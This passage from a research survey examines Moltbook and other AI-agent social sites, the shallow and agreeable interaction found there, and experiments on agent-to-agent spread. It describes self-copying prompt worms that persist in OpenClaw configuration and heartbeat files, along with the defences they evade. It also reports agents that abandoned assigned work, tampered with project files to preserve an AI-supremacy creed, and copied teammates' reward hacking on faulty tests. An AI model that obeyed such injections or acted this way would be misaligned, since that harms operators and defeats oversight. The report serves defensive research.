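Short threads do not explain this difference. Among threads with at least three relevant replies, 27.8 per cent on Moltbook included a challenge, compared with 65.5 per cent on PTT. But the Moltbook sample is small, with only 61 threads that had a relevant reply, 13 of which included a challenge. A language model classified the replies, but the difference between threads remained after corrections based on two human annotators' judgments.

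Zerhoudi and colleagues found even less disagreement across the site. Only 0.01 per cent of the links they examined between comments and posts expressed a conflict, and 64.6 per cent showed no argumentative connection. Of the 6.7 million comments, 1,084 had received a downvote.

Agreement could come from shared norms or from training, since a model trained to be agreeable would behave in much the same way towards a stranger. Agreement among agents that run on the same model is also weak evidence of a common standard, for the reason eudaemon_0 gave about chains of auditors. Agents did sometimes object, as when they warned about risky instructions, but those warnings may also come from training.

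### Comparison with early Reddit

Most of these studies cover Moltbook's first weeks, when relationships might not yet have had time to develop. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) covers Moltbook until 31 July and compares it with Reddit between January and July 2008. Reddit had just begun to let users create their own communities, so both sites were at a similar stage.

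Early Reddit grew steadily over six months, whereas Moltbook peaked in its second week and then declined. Many agents tried the site briefly and never returned. Only 25 per cent of Moltbook's active accounts ever commented, compared with 41 per cent on Reddit, but those that did averaged about 390 comments each, compared with 62 on Reddit. Moltbook therefore had far more comments than early Reddit but fewer commenters.

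Di Ciocco and colleagues sorted groups of three accounts in each site's comment network by who commented on whom. On Moltbook, the most overrepresented arrangement was one account commenting on two others that did not comment back or on each other. Reddit had more pairs of users who commented on each other and more chains, in which one user comments on a second who comments on a third.

This comparison is more useful than one between separate reciprocity figures because it uses the same method for both sites. But a few heavy commenters can dominate the result. An account that comments on 10,000 others, none of which reply or interact with each other, creates about 50 million one-way groups of three. If a thousand accounts each comment on ten others instead, they create only 45,000. The result describes the network as a whole and may not describe a typical agent well.

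Moltbook's communities were also less distinct from each other than Reddit's, and their posts matched their names less closely. Both differences grew over time, so six months of activity had not made Moltbook more like early Reddit. On Reddit, communities that shared many users tended to cover similar subjects, with an average similarity of 0.61 compared with 0.34 for random groupings. The figures for Moltbook were 0.43 and 0.35, so agents' choice of submolts was only loosely related to subject.

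### Why interaction was shallow

Spam is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can remove it. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded flooded posts with a total of about 10 million comments, half of all those they had stored, and the remaining discussions were still shallow. Lu and colleagues flagged 66.1 per cent of accounts as possible puppets, and removing them didn't make participation equal. Spam may still have reduced genuine conversation, because an agent that spent its visit reading canned comments had less opportunity to find one worth answering, and removing the spam afterwards cannot undo that.

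High turnover probably accounts for some of the missing replies. An agent that has stopped visiting can't reply, so a fairer measure of reciprocity would include only pairs that stayed active long enough to respond. Turnover would not explain why agents that did reply seldom disagreed.

The language models are a better explanation for the agreement. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) measured the similarity between comments as 0.225 on Reddit, 0.321 on Moltbook and 0.458 in a simulation using a single model. Moltbook's mixture of models and configurations may have made its comments more varied than the simulation's, though they were still less varied than people's. The threads were about different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive. Simulated agents with goals, memories and a social setting have formed relationships, so models are capable of more than they showed on Moltbook.

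Lu and colleagues argue that the arrangement of interactions matters more than the model. They tested 22 models in pairs, in groups of three or five, and in groups around a central agent, and found that their measure of equal participation hardly differed between models. But the researchers had assigned the groups, so this result was almost guaranteed. They also tested whether agents would adopt a norm of stating their confidence in technical discussions. Depending on the model, adoption ranged from almost no agents to almost all of them, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

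Papers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents had lasting memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that they had none between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou list memory as one of the site's distinctive features. An OpenClaw agent can save notes in MEMORY.md but may not record whom it talked to. Poor memory could easily prevent an agent from resuming a conversation. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of disagreement, because an agent can challenge a post without remembering earlier sessions. The agents on the wiki also developed shared patterns without any such memory.

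Moltbook's feed and instructions probably had a large effect on how deep discussions went. An agent received a list of posts and could answer one immediately, but it had to fetch the comments to follow a discussion. In Li's data, 85.9 per cent of first contacts between agents were on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, which suggests that agents mostly answered whatever was new. The best evidence for this explanation is the effect of changes to the checklist, since the agents' models and memories are unlikely to have all changed on the same day.

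Lu and colleagues say that separating the platform's effects from the agents' would require data from a second AI platform with a different design. Even then, the two sites would probably attract different agents and operators. A more informative experiment would run several copies of one forum with randomly assigned agents, changing only one feature in each. One copy could show agents the replies to their own comments before any new posts, another could keep a reliable record of past conversations, and a third could use different models. If the feed were responsible for short exchanges, the first change should lengthen them even with the same models and memory. Researchers could also give people the same short list of posts and the same timed visits to see how much they would converse.

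## Other social platforms for AI agents

Language models were posting to one another well before Moltbook opened, and dozens of similar sites followed within weeks. Some had quite different rules, so comparing them with Moltbook helps separate what agents do on any such site from the effects of Moltbook's design.

### Earlier platforms

The best-known forerunner is a 2023 Stanford University simulation in which 25 agents lived in a small virtual world and talked to each other. The researchers wrote all the characters and ran all the software. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), a test of whether agents protect their users' privacy, describes the simulation as a sandbox, and Lee and colleagues point out that its agents shared cooperative goals. The agents also had no owners with something to sell. Other simulations have since run up to a million agents, over five times as many as have ever posted or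 commented on Moltbook. Moltbook was new mainly because thousands of unconnected people supplied its agents, many of which could also act outside the site.

Chirper, which opened in April 2023, lets the public create agents but not run them. A user writes a short description of a character, and the platform's language model determines what the character posts and whom it follows. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that Chirper had over 45,000 accounts within a few months, most of them active.

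On Butterflies, an app from 2024, users had more say in what their characters did. Lewis explains that they could chat with a character privately, have it post pictures of its supposed activities, and prompt it to post on other characters' feeds. Her own character, meant to be an existentialist, posted selfies in a beret. These activities were fictional because the character had no tools to do anything. It also took no account of other characters' replies. By contrast, an OpenClaw agent that posts about fixing a program may really have fixed it, and it can record the work in MEMORY.md.

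### The sites that followed Moltbook

By February 2026 a directory named Moltiverse listed more than 50 active sites for agents, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. Many copied a human service. MoltX and Clawk resembled X, MoltOverflow resembled the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and 4claw and AgentChan resembled the anonymous image board 4chan. On RentAHuman, agents could hire people for physical tasks. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026), a study of what such communities might offer education, reports over 130 platforms, many of them short-lived. New ones were still appearing in November, when Lane (2026) announced in *Yawplet* a site for messages of up to 500 characters, the first of eight sites for agents by the same developer.

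Few of these sites have left much evidence beyond their own publicity. The table compares four of the better-documented platforms with Moltbook.

| Platform | Opened | Who runs the site | Who runs the agents | How an agent joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirper | April 2023 | A company in Brisbane | The platform | A user writes a description |
| Moltbook | 28 January 2026 | Meta, after buying it | Their operators | The operator confirms by email and a post on X |
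| Meoseum | 31 January 2026 | Min Daesik, a novice programmer | Their operators | Through an API, for "verified AI" only |
| Botmadang | 1 February 2026 | Kim Sunghoon, head of the AI start-up Upstage | Their operators | The owner obtains an API key and registers the agent |
| MoltMatch | By mid-February 2026 | Nectar AI | Their operators | The agent sets up a dating profile |

Chirper's location comes from RNWY, a registry of AI agents. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of active agents for Meoseum, Botmadang or MoltMatch, so it is unclear how much smaller than Moltbook they were.

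### Chirper, where the platform runs the agents

Two studies from 2026 describe how Chirper works. At each step, the software prompts the model to pick from a list of actions that includes posting, replying, liking, disliking, following, searching the web and looking up trending posts. Each agent also has a memory of its past posts and actions. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the platform used several language models during the study, and users could not directly control their characters after creating them.

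There is less doubt about who wrote the posts on Chirper than on Moltbook, because the platform's models produce the text, while anyone with a Moltbook agent's key can post whatever they like. A Chirper user can still steer a character through its description, but researchers can study that influence with data they don't have for Moltbook. They have the descriptions, and *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) identified 4,805 agents without one, which provide a comparison group for measuring how much the descriptions matter.

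The study's claim that Chirper's process adds no bias towards any decision or content seems too strong. A model that has to choose from a list of social media actions will behave like a social media user, and showing it trending posts favors posts that are already popular. The list is roughly equivalent to Moltbook's heartbeat checklist, except that Chirper agents can't ignore it.

While Chirper was running all of its agents itself, its network developed one of the patterns that researchers found on Moltbook. A few accounts had far more connections than the rest, in a distribution also found in human networks. This inequality therefore doesn't require token minting or operators' scripts. Trending lists or simple copying could be enough to produce it.

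The topics of Chirper's posts were less like Moltbook's. They covered everyday chatter, hobbies, entertainment, science and politics, with some philosophy. This fits how people set up the agents, because a character described as having a hobby has something to discuss besides being an AI. But the descriptions did not fully determine the posts. Each description assigned its character a gender, yet how closely the character's posts matched the usual norms for that gender varied over time.

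A malicious post can also do much less harm through a Chirper agent. The agent can read hostile text on the site or the web, but its listed actions don't include opening its owner's email, running commands or making payments, so the worst result would probably be a bad post or an unwise follow.

### Meoseum and Botmadang

Min Daesik created Meoseum in reaction to Moltbook. In The Asia Business Daily's *He Sleeps While I Work*, he said he had found Moltbook interesting until he grew tired of the crypto advertisements and other spam. He had been learning to program for less than two months when he built the first version of Meoseum in three hours with Google's Gemini 3.0.

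The site's name means "servant", and Min instructed agents to think of themselves as servants and to write in a style common on Korean forums. Many of the resulting posts were complaints. One agent wrote that its master slept while it worked without pay, and another wrote that most of the masters on the site could not code. Min said he had not expected agents to insult people.

Moltbook's instructions said "your human" instead, and friendly posts about operators were common there. The two sites opened three days apart and probably attracted similar assistants, so the contrast is decent evidence that a few words in a platform's instructions can set the tone of agents' posts about their owners. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because people who sent an agent to a forum for servants may have wanted it to grumble, and some presumably told it to. Min also ran a board where agents were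 to keep the same style but think of themselves as university professors. Comparing posts by the same agents on both boards would be a better test, but nobody appears to have done it.

Posts about autonomy appeared on Meoseum too. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-only SNS platforms proliferate with the rise of vibe coding* quotes an agent that was reading the feed while its master slept. The agent wrote that it was unsure whether this was autonomy or it was "merely executing the repetitive tasks" its master had scheduled. Introspective posts therefore do not depend on the wording of Moltbook's skill file. But Meoseum is not an independent case, because its founder and probably many of its users had already seen what agents were writing on Moltbook.

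Fights between agents were a problem that studies of Moltbook rarely mention. According to Min, some people registered an agent and then ordered it to insult other agents or start arguments. If Min is right, the agreeableness that agents showed on Moltbook is only a default that an operator can override with an instruction. Lee and colleagues argue that when agents have little autonomy, any society they form belongs to their operators rather than to the agents. Two owners quarrelling through their agents would be a good example.

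Less is known about what happened on Botmadang. The Asia Business Daily's *While You Are Asleep* describes a general board, a philosophy section and a technology forum, all in Korean. Agents can vote posts up or down and browse sub-communities, so the design is close to Moltbook's. The Korea Times' *AI-only social media in Korea draws curiosity, concern* lists two more Korean forums, Ingan-outside and PolyReply. It also reports that industry officials say posts on such sites reflect how owners have customized their agents.

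### MoltMatch

Two dating sites for agents used the name MoltMatch. Programmers built the first. The company Nectar AI later released its own version, where agents look for partners for their operators. The news agency AFP examined Nectar AI's site in a report that The Star published as *Hot bots* (2026).

Luo, a 21-year-old user of the site, had told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to see what it could do. He hadn't intended it to join a dating site, but the agent did so and began screening potential dates for him. This is a more useful example of autonomy than most Moltbook posts because both the instruction and the outcome are known, at least from Luo's account. A vague instruction could also have unexpected results on Moltbook, where it might produce an odd post, but on MoltMatch it led to a public description of Luo's love life.

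AFP also found that a popular profile, named June Wu, used a model's photographs without her consent. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. However, the entry's summary is AI-generated, and an operator could equally have chosen the photographs and told an agent to use them. Either way, the profile harmed a woman who had never joined the site, so letting only willing operators register agents would not have protected her.

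June Wu was the third "most wanted" profile on the site with only nine matches, which suggests that few agents were active there or that they were very selective.

### Registration and identity checks

Meoseum, Botmadang and Moltbook all bar people from posting, but none of their known entry requirements prevents it. *BotMadang*, a skill file for Botmadang, contains a few lines of Python that send a request with the agent's API key, and a person can run them too. The forum 1F916, which Rheingold (2026) shared in August, doesn't try to keep people out. It has no accounts or logins and identifies each participant by a cryptographic key. Its front page tells human visitors that nothing stops them from "posting by hand".

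Running the agents centrally, as Chirper does, is the only one of these designs that mostly removes doubt about who writes the posts. But people then can't bring their own assistants, with their own files and tools, and those assistants were what made Moltbook interesting.

A site that leaves authorship open can still limit mass registration. Harper's *Bulletin live* presents a message board where registering each new key requires solving a computational puzzle that takes about a million guesses on average. At a million guesses a second, registering 500,000 accounts, as Gal Nagli did on Moltbook, would take about six days. A graphics card making a billion guesses a second would need about nine minutes, so the puzzle discourages casual abuse more than determined abuse.

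### Moderation and ownership

Moltbook at first relied on limits in its skill file but did not reliably enforce them. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a later file, rules.md, that set rate limits and restricted what new agents could do in communities. Meoseum's moderation depended on Min himself. He deleted owners' personal information that agents with too many permissions had posted. He said he had barely slept during the site's first week.

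Agents leaked private information on both sites, despite different instructions and moderators. The most likely common cause is the access that operators had given the agents. A moderator can shorten the time a leaked address stays public, but can't stop an agent from posting it or retrieve it from anyone who has already copied it.

*Governance by Design* (2026), which surveyed more than fifty projects around OpenClaw, warns that Meta's purchase put the main agent network under one company whose interests may differ from the community's. The concern is reasonable, but independence doesn't guarantee good oversight. On Meoseum, one inexperienced programmer wrote the agents' instructions, ran the server and decided which posts to remove, whereas Meta has the staff to check a database before it opens to the public.

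### Scores, trading and exposure to posts

Nearly all of these sites show some measure of popularity, such as votes on Moltbook and Botmadang, likes on Chirper or matches on MoltMatch. Faked votes on a very large scale are documented only on Moltbook, but the June Wu profile shows that a ranking can promote a fake even when the counting is correct.

Trading depended less on Moltbook's rules than it might seem, because minting needed no payment system on the site and could happen on any forum with public posts. In early February, Min complained about insults and leaked data rather than crypto spam, but his site was only four days old. Token promoters need an audience, so Moltbook's size and fame probably made it a more attractive target than a small Korean forum. Removing payment features would do little to stop crypto spam, but limits on repeated text and new accounts might.

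Other agents' posts also pose a danger on other platforms where operators bring their own agents. On the Chinese-language forum InStreet, agents can post, send messages and join groups, and skills.sh's *InStreet Operator* also lists literary, arena, oracle and games sections. An automated audit on skills.sh examined an InStreet skill that makes the agent check the forum on a heartbeat, much as Moltbook's does. The audit warned that strangers' posts could directly influence what the agent does, and that the skill had the model copy its API key into commands in plain text. These are faults in the skill's design, and the audit did not record an attack. Even so, if an agent regularly visits several such forums, an attacker on any of them can reach it, and the agent may carry what it reads there to the others.

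## Experiments on what spreads from agent to agent

Studies of Moltbook's archives found few signs that agents changed one another's behavior, and they could not show whether any agent obeyed a malicious post. Archives are poor evidence on both questions. If two agents write about molting, the second may have copied the first, or both may run on the same model, load the same SOUL.md and read the same feed. An experimenter can separate these causes by showing a message to only some of a group of identical agents. The experimenter can also check the agents' files afterwards, which outsiders cannot do for agents on Moltbook.

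### Early tests of self-copying prompts

A prompt worm is a prompt injection that also makes the agent pass the same text on to other agents. Unlike an ordinary injection, it can reach agents that never read the attacker's own post, because every agent that obeys it becomes a new source.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration of malicious text spreading between agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one set-up, the agents worked in sequence. The first read an email, PDF or web page containing the malicious text, and later agents, such as a summarizer and an editor, worked on what earlier ones passed to them. When agents could see only part of the earlier messages, malicious text that didn't copy itself seldom got past the second agent. Self-copying text got further, though it succeeded about 20 per cent less often than when all the agents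 shared a full message history.

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attacks better overall than the more capable GPT-4o, because it often garbled the malicious text or failed to carry out the task. GPT-4o ignored the malicious text in 66 per cent of the attacks that failed against it, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent carrying the text at the start. The text reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and after about 11 turns in a town of 50. Spreading through five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, as one would expect when each new carrier passes the text to others.

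This happened only when the text also exploited the agents' memory. Each agent could recall three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. The malicious text normally scored 1.94 out of 10 with GPT-4o and died out after three turns. It took over the towns when it included a trick that raised its score to 10. An agent that forgets an instruction can't pass it on, which is why later worms are designed to get into files that load at every session. The towns are otherwise weak evidence about personal agents, since the agents in them did no work for an owner.

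Most defences did little by themselves. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced successful attacks by only 5 per cent. When other agents' text was marked with a special symbol, 76 per cent of attacks still succeeded once Lee and Tiwari adapted their attack to it. Using both defences together stopped every attack, but Lee and Tiwari tested only attacks written by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might succeed.

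### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested OpenClaw, the software most Moltbook agents ran on. On an isolated network of unmodified OpenClaw agents, an infected agent tried to pass the worm, a set of instructions, to a new agent by sharing a web link, recommending a skill or sending the instructions directly. A trial counted as a success only if the new agent saved the instructions in a configuration file, carried them out after a restart, and passed them on in a later conversation about something else.

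By this strict measure, 63 per cent of 2,250 trials succeeded. The rate depended heavily on the model and on whether the infected agent could try again after a refusal.

| Model | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

Even a first attempt could run to eight conversational turns, and a worm on Moltbook would rarely get that many because most comments there received no reply. The list also includes no Claude model, although most Moltbook agents ran on Claude. The 63 per cent figure is good evidence that OpenClaw's design allows a worm, but it isn't an estimate of how many Moltbook agents would have been infected.

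Skills were the most effective route, at 82 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for direct instructions and 51 per cent for web links. GLM-5 resisted most links and direct requests but accepted the malicious skill nine times in ten. This fits what security researchers found about malicious skills on ClawHub.

Once the worm was in a configuration file, no agent removed it over five restarts in any of 90 further trials. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops from one agent to the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through links and 3.0 through direct instructions. A link or a skill stays the same however many agents share it, but a model that repeats an instruction tends to reword it. After a few retellings, an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a peer, and agents were less likely to follow it.

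### Which defences stopped it

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested three warnings that operators can add to an agent's configuration files, all taken from templates that people use. Without any warning, the worm succeeded in 65 per cent of trials on the four models in this test. General advice to be careful lowered the rate to 55 per cent, and a rule to treat other people's text as data lowered it to 53 per cent. A specific rule against changing configuration files at a stranger's request lowered it to 37 per cent. When the rule and the worm were in the same file, the model often gave them equal authority and followed whichever gave clearer steps.

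Restricting agents' use of the command line stopped the harmful commands completely, but agents still saved the worm in 75 per cent of trials and passed it on in 70 per cent. An operator who saw no damage could easily have concluded that the agent was uninfected.

OpenClaw's sandbox reduced the worm's success rate to zero at every stage. The agent made its changes inside a temporary container, and the software discarded them at the end of the session, so the worm never reached the real configuration file. Useful changes to those files presumably disappear too. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox turned on. People who publish their configuration may not be typical, but low use is unsurprising because OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off by default.

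Other agent software has the same weakness. A version of the worm adapted for Hermes Agent succeeded in 57 per cent of trials on MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91 per cent for the skill route on OpenClaw. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands, and its scanner blocked the original worm every time but missed all the reworded versions.

### Crossing between different agent programs

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether a worm could pass between agents built on different software. They used three open-source programs, which they leave unnamed while the developers deal with the flaws, and connected the agents through messaging apps. In each program, one message started a chain of infections that reached three agents. A chain that crossed from one program to another also reached three agents. Nobody changed the worm to suit the new software or took part after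 the first message.

Much of the spread happened through the heartbeat, which wakes an agent at set times. When an agent had saved malicious text among its scheduled tasks, the next heartbeat returned that text to the model, and the agent then sent it to a shared channel. Models followed instructions in task files such as HEARTBEAT.md more often than instructions in files that describe the agent's identity, such as SOUL.md. Zha and Wang suggest that this is because the software presents scheduled tasks to the model much like user requests. On this evidence, HEARTBEAT.md needs at least as much protection as SOUL.md.

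The success rates are hard to interpret. Zha and Wang report that agents complied every time on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they withhold most of their detailed measurements, and both models are small and well behind the best of 2026.

They also show why restricting permissions is an awkward defence on its own. An agent without permission to send messages could catch the worm but not spread it, while one without permission to write files could spread the worm but not keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also took away most of what makes a personal agent useful. Their alternative tracks which files untrusted text has influenced and limits what an agent may do after reading such text. It blocked all the attacks in the one program where they tried it.

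This defence would be difficult to apply on Moltbook because its list of risky actions includes sending messages to other agents. An agent that had just read a stranger's post could not reply to it. A forum agent would need a looser rule, perhaps one that allowed replies but blocked commands and changes to files. That rule would protect the operator's computer, but the agent could still repeat the worm's text to others.

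### When a worm would grow

A high success rate doesn't guarantee an epidemic, and a low one doesn't rule it out, because the outcome also depends on how many agents read each message. On a forum, the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces is roughly:

new carriers per carrier = readers × share who obey × share of those who repost

The worm grows if each carrier produces more than one new carrier on average, and dies out if each produces fewer. Suppose that 4.9 per cent of readers obey and half of those repost the text. With 100 readers per post, each carrier produces 100 × 0.049 × 0.5 = 2.45 new ones. If every carrier keeps finding 100 fresh readers, the fifth generation has about 88 carriers. With 20 readers per post, each carrier produces 0.49 new ones, and the outbreak averages about two carriers in total, including the first. The break-even point is about 41 readers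 per post.

These inputs are only illustrative. The 4.9 per cent is the share of replies to attacks on Moltbook that sounded compliant, not the share of instructions that agents obeyed, and the half is an assumption.

By the same calculation, a defence doesn't have to reach everyone. If each carrier produces 2.45 new ones, protecting 60 per cent of readers would cut that figure to 0.98, and the worm would slowly die out. Averages can also mislead on a site like Moltbook, where most posts vanished quickly and a few stayed near the top of the "hot" list for weeks. Most chains would end almost at once, but a single post at the top of that list could expose thousands of readers to the worm.

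Zhang, Wei and colleagues make a similar calculation for 40,000 OpenClaw agents that each meet five others per cycle. Even on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per cycle. If operators cleaned 5 per cent of infected agents in every cycle, the infected share of the population would settle at about 95 per cent. If they cleaned half, it would still be between 37 and 58 per cent, depending on the model.

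That projection is closer to a worst case than a forecast. It assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and that each contact is as likely to spread the worm as it was in the laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that a real worm would spread more slowly, since other messages would compete for attention, people might notice odd requests, and operators configure their agents differently.

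### Whether a worm has spread outside a laboratory

Early prompt worms were research projects. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and classed three as AI worms: *Prompt Infection*; Morris II, which spread between email assistants; and AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code.

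OpenAI has since found self-copying injections in its own training runs. It disclosed them on 25 September 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses in its models, found the injections in June during work on GPT-5.6, according to the Chinese news report *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026). In the simplest example, an email made an assistant answer in Spanish and copy the instruction into its reply, where the next assistant could pick it up. An attack that moved through Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5, so the weakness is not confined to small models. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of such injections in real incidents and was training future models to resist them.

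This statement covers only what OpenAI knew in late September. In October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Worms* that Anthropic had identified AI worms as a new threat. But "AI worm" can mean either a prompt worm, which depends on an agent reading and obeying a message, or malware that relies on a language model to make a hacker's decisions. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, describes a research worm of the second kind, which spreads between devices without human guidance. News of an "AI worm" therefore does not necessarily mean that a prompt worm has spread among real agents.

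### Beliefs that agents pass on

A message might also spread because agents take up its ideas and repeat them. To study this, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, had a language model repeatedly alter a set of candidate messages and kept those that spread best. Their results therefore show how far an idea can spread after this selection, which may be much further than an ordinary Moltbook post would.

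In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had instructions to spread a belief by direct message. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if, at the end of the experiment, its MEMORY.md clearly argued for the belief. Concern for whales and for the welfare of AI spread fairly widely. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but did not spread at all among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

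Converted agents changed what they did as well as what they wrote. Agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their assigned work to write code for translating whale calls. Some agents on Gemini 3 Flash that had converted to AI supremacy tampered with project files and added scripts to preserve their creed. They seldom went further, and an agent sent a command to the cloud system it was running on in only one trial of 20. The agents' language was as theatrical as anything on Moltbook, so these results fairly directly support the view that role-play can have practical effects.

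A second experiment came closer to Moltbook's conditions. Agents started with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, met one other agent at a time, and after each meeting kept only what they had saved to files. Some beliefs survived ten hops from agent to agent, but many changed on the way. A message about American dominance turned into a note about the Linux computers the agents ran on. A call for AI rights became just a practice of treating the next mind in the chain as real, with no stance on rights.

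These diluted messages spread as well as the originals, so wording can evidently stay popular after the idea behind it is lost. Lewis counted thousands of Moltbook posts and comments that use the word isnād, but the count doesn't show how many of the agents using it still meant a method for checking sources.

The successful messages tended to drift towards consciousness, persistence and "resonance", whatever belief the researchers started from. Agents on Moltbook wrote about similar themes, perhaps partly because models readily repeat them to one another. But a language model wrote the message variants, so the themes may reflect that model's habits more than its readers' preferences.

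Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with no task or established identity were easier to convert. This could apply to many agents on Moltbook, because a timer triggered their visits and they had no work to do there. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. Warnings worked much less well against AgentWorm, which still succeeded 37 per cent of the time against even the most specific rule. The two studies used different models, and AgentWorm could also arrive inside a skill, which an agent has more reason to trust than an unfamiliar agent's opinion. Adding a warning takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it does not replace a sandbox.

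### Cheating learned from teammates

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether agents pick up bad habits from each other without being asked to in a message. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (counting each agent once per round) and registered the designs and predictions in advance.

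Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code to fit the tests, and agents had to report the problem if they could not finish. Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Of those in teams, 4 per cent cheated when the file contained only honest work, and 94 per cent cheated when it showed a cheat that the system had accepted. The instructions and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference is strong evidence of influence, which studies of Moltbook's archives could not provide.

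Part of the effect came from apparent permission to cheat. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Among team agents given an empty file and no such statement, 4 of 68 cheated. When a added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

But permission can't fully explain the cheating, since most agents still cheated after the reversal. Honest solutions always failed the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed a way to pass it. In another experiment, rejecting cheats but leaving them visible gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

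The 94 per cent comes from gpt-5.6-luna, the only model Vaid used in the first 14 experiments. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. How far a habit spreads through a mixed population would therefore depend heavily on which models its members use.

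### Cheating in networks of 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

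The networks worked on two programming problems, and all the cheating happened on the first. On the second, none of 3,055 agents broke the rule, although a planted cheater was present there too. Some agents on the first problem cheated before any neighbour had, perhaps because they had seen honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty file. The 44 per cent therefore probably includes some agents that would have cheated without copying anyone.

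Warnings from honest agents helped if they came in time. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds. In small teams with a warning in the group chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did when the system had already accepted it. Putting the warning in the file above an honest agent's code, instead of in the chat, made almost no difference to cheating. Moltbook's warnings mostly appeared in comments, which many readers may never have fetched.

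### What carries over to individually run agents

Vaid's agents shared a task, faced an obstacle that honest work could not overcome, and could copy a teammate's solution. Most Moltbook posts gave agents nothing as useful to copy. This may be why Li, Li and Zhou found that votes, which may resemble "accepted" labels, had no measurable effect on what agents wrote next. A closer parallel to Vaid's experiment would be a post explaining how to get around a limit that many agents face, such as CircuitDreamer's working code for casting extra votes.

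Memory is another difference. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. An OpenClaw agent beginning a new session is in a similar position, so bad habits might fade between sessions unless the agent writes them into its files as a method to reuse.

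Agents with a common purpose can also find their own ways to communicate. The agents that edited a public wiki during a timed test were all taking the same test, so each could clearly use what the others had learned.

Individually run agents usually have different owners and tasks, so they have less reason to cooperate. That can change when many operators want the same thing, as they did when their agents minted tokens on Moltbook. More generally, agents can pass methods to each other wherever they can write to a place that the others can read. Moltbook was such a place, and anybody could join.

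### Models trained on Moltbook posts

Moltbook's posts could also influence agents that never visit the site, if developers train models on those posts. Brach and colleagues tested this by giving an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, further training on about 232,000 posts. They used three strengths of training, each with more passes through the data and larger changes to the model than the one before. They also trained the same model in the same ways on an equal number of Reddit posts.

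The truthfulness test, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions. The score here is the share of questions for which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. To measure alignment, a second language model graded the trained model's answers to open questions, giving higher scores for better behavior.

| Training data | Strength | Truthfulness | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
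| None added | – | 0.366 | 93.1 |
| Moltbook | Low | 0.231 | 90.6 |
| Moltbook | Medium | 0.212 | 80.0 |
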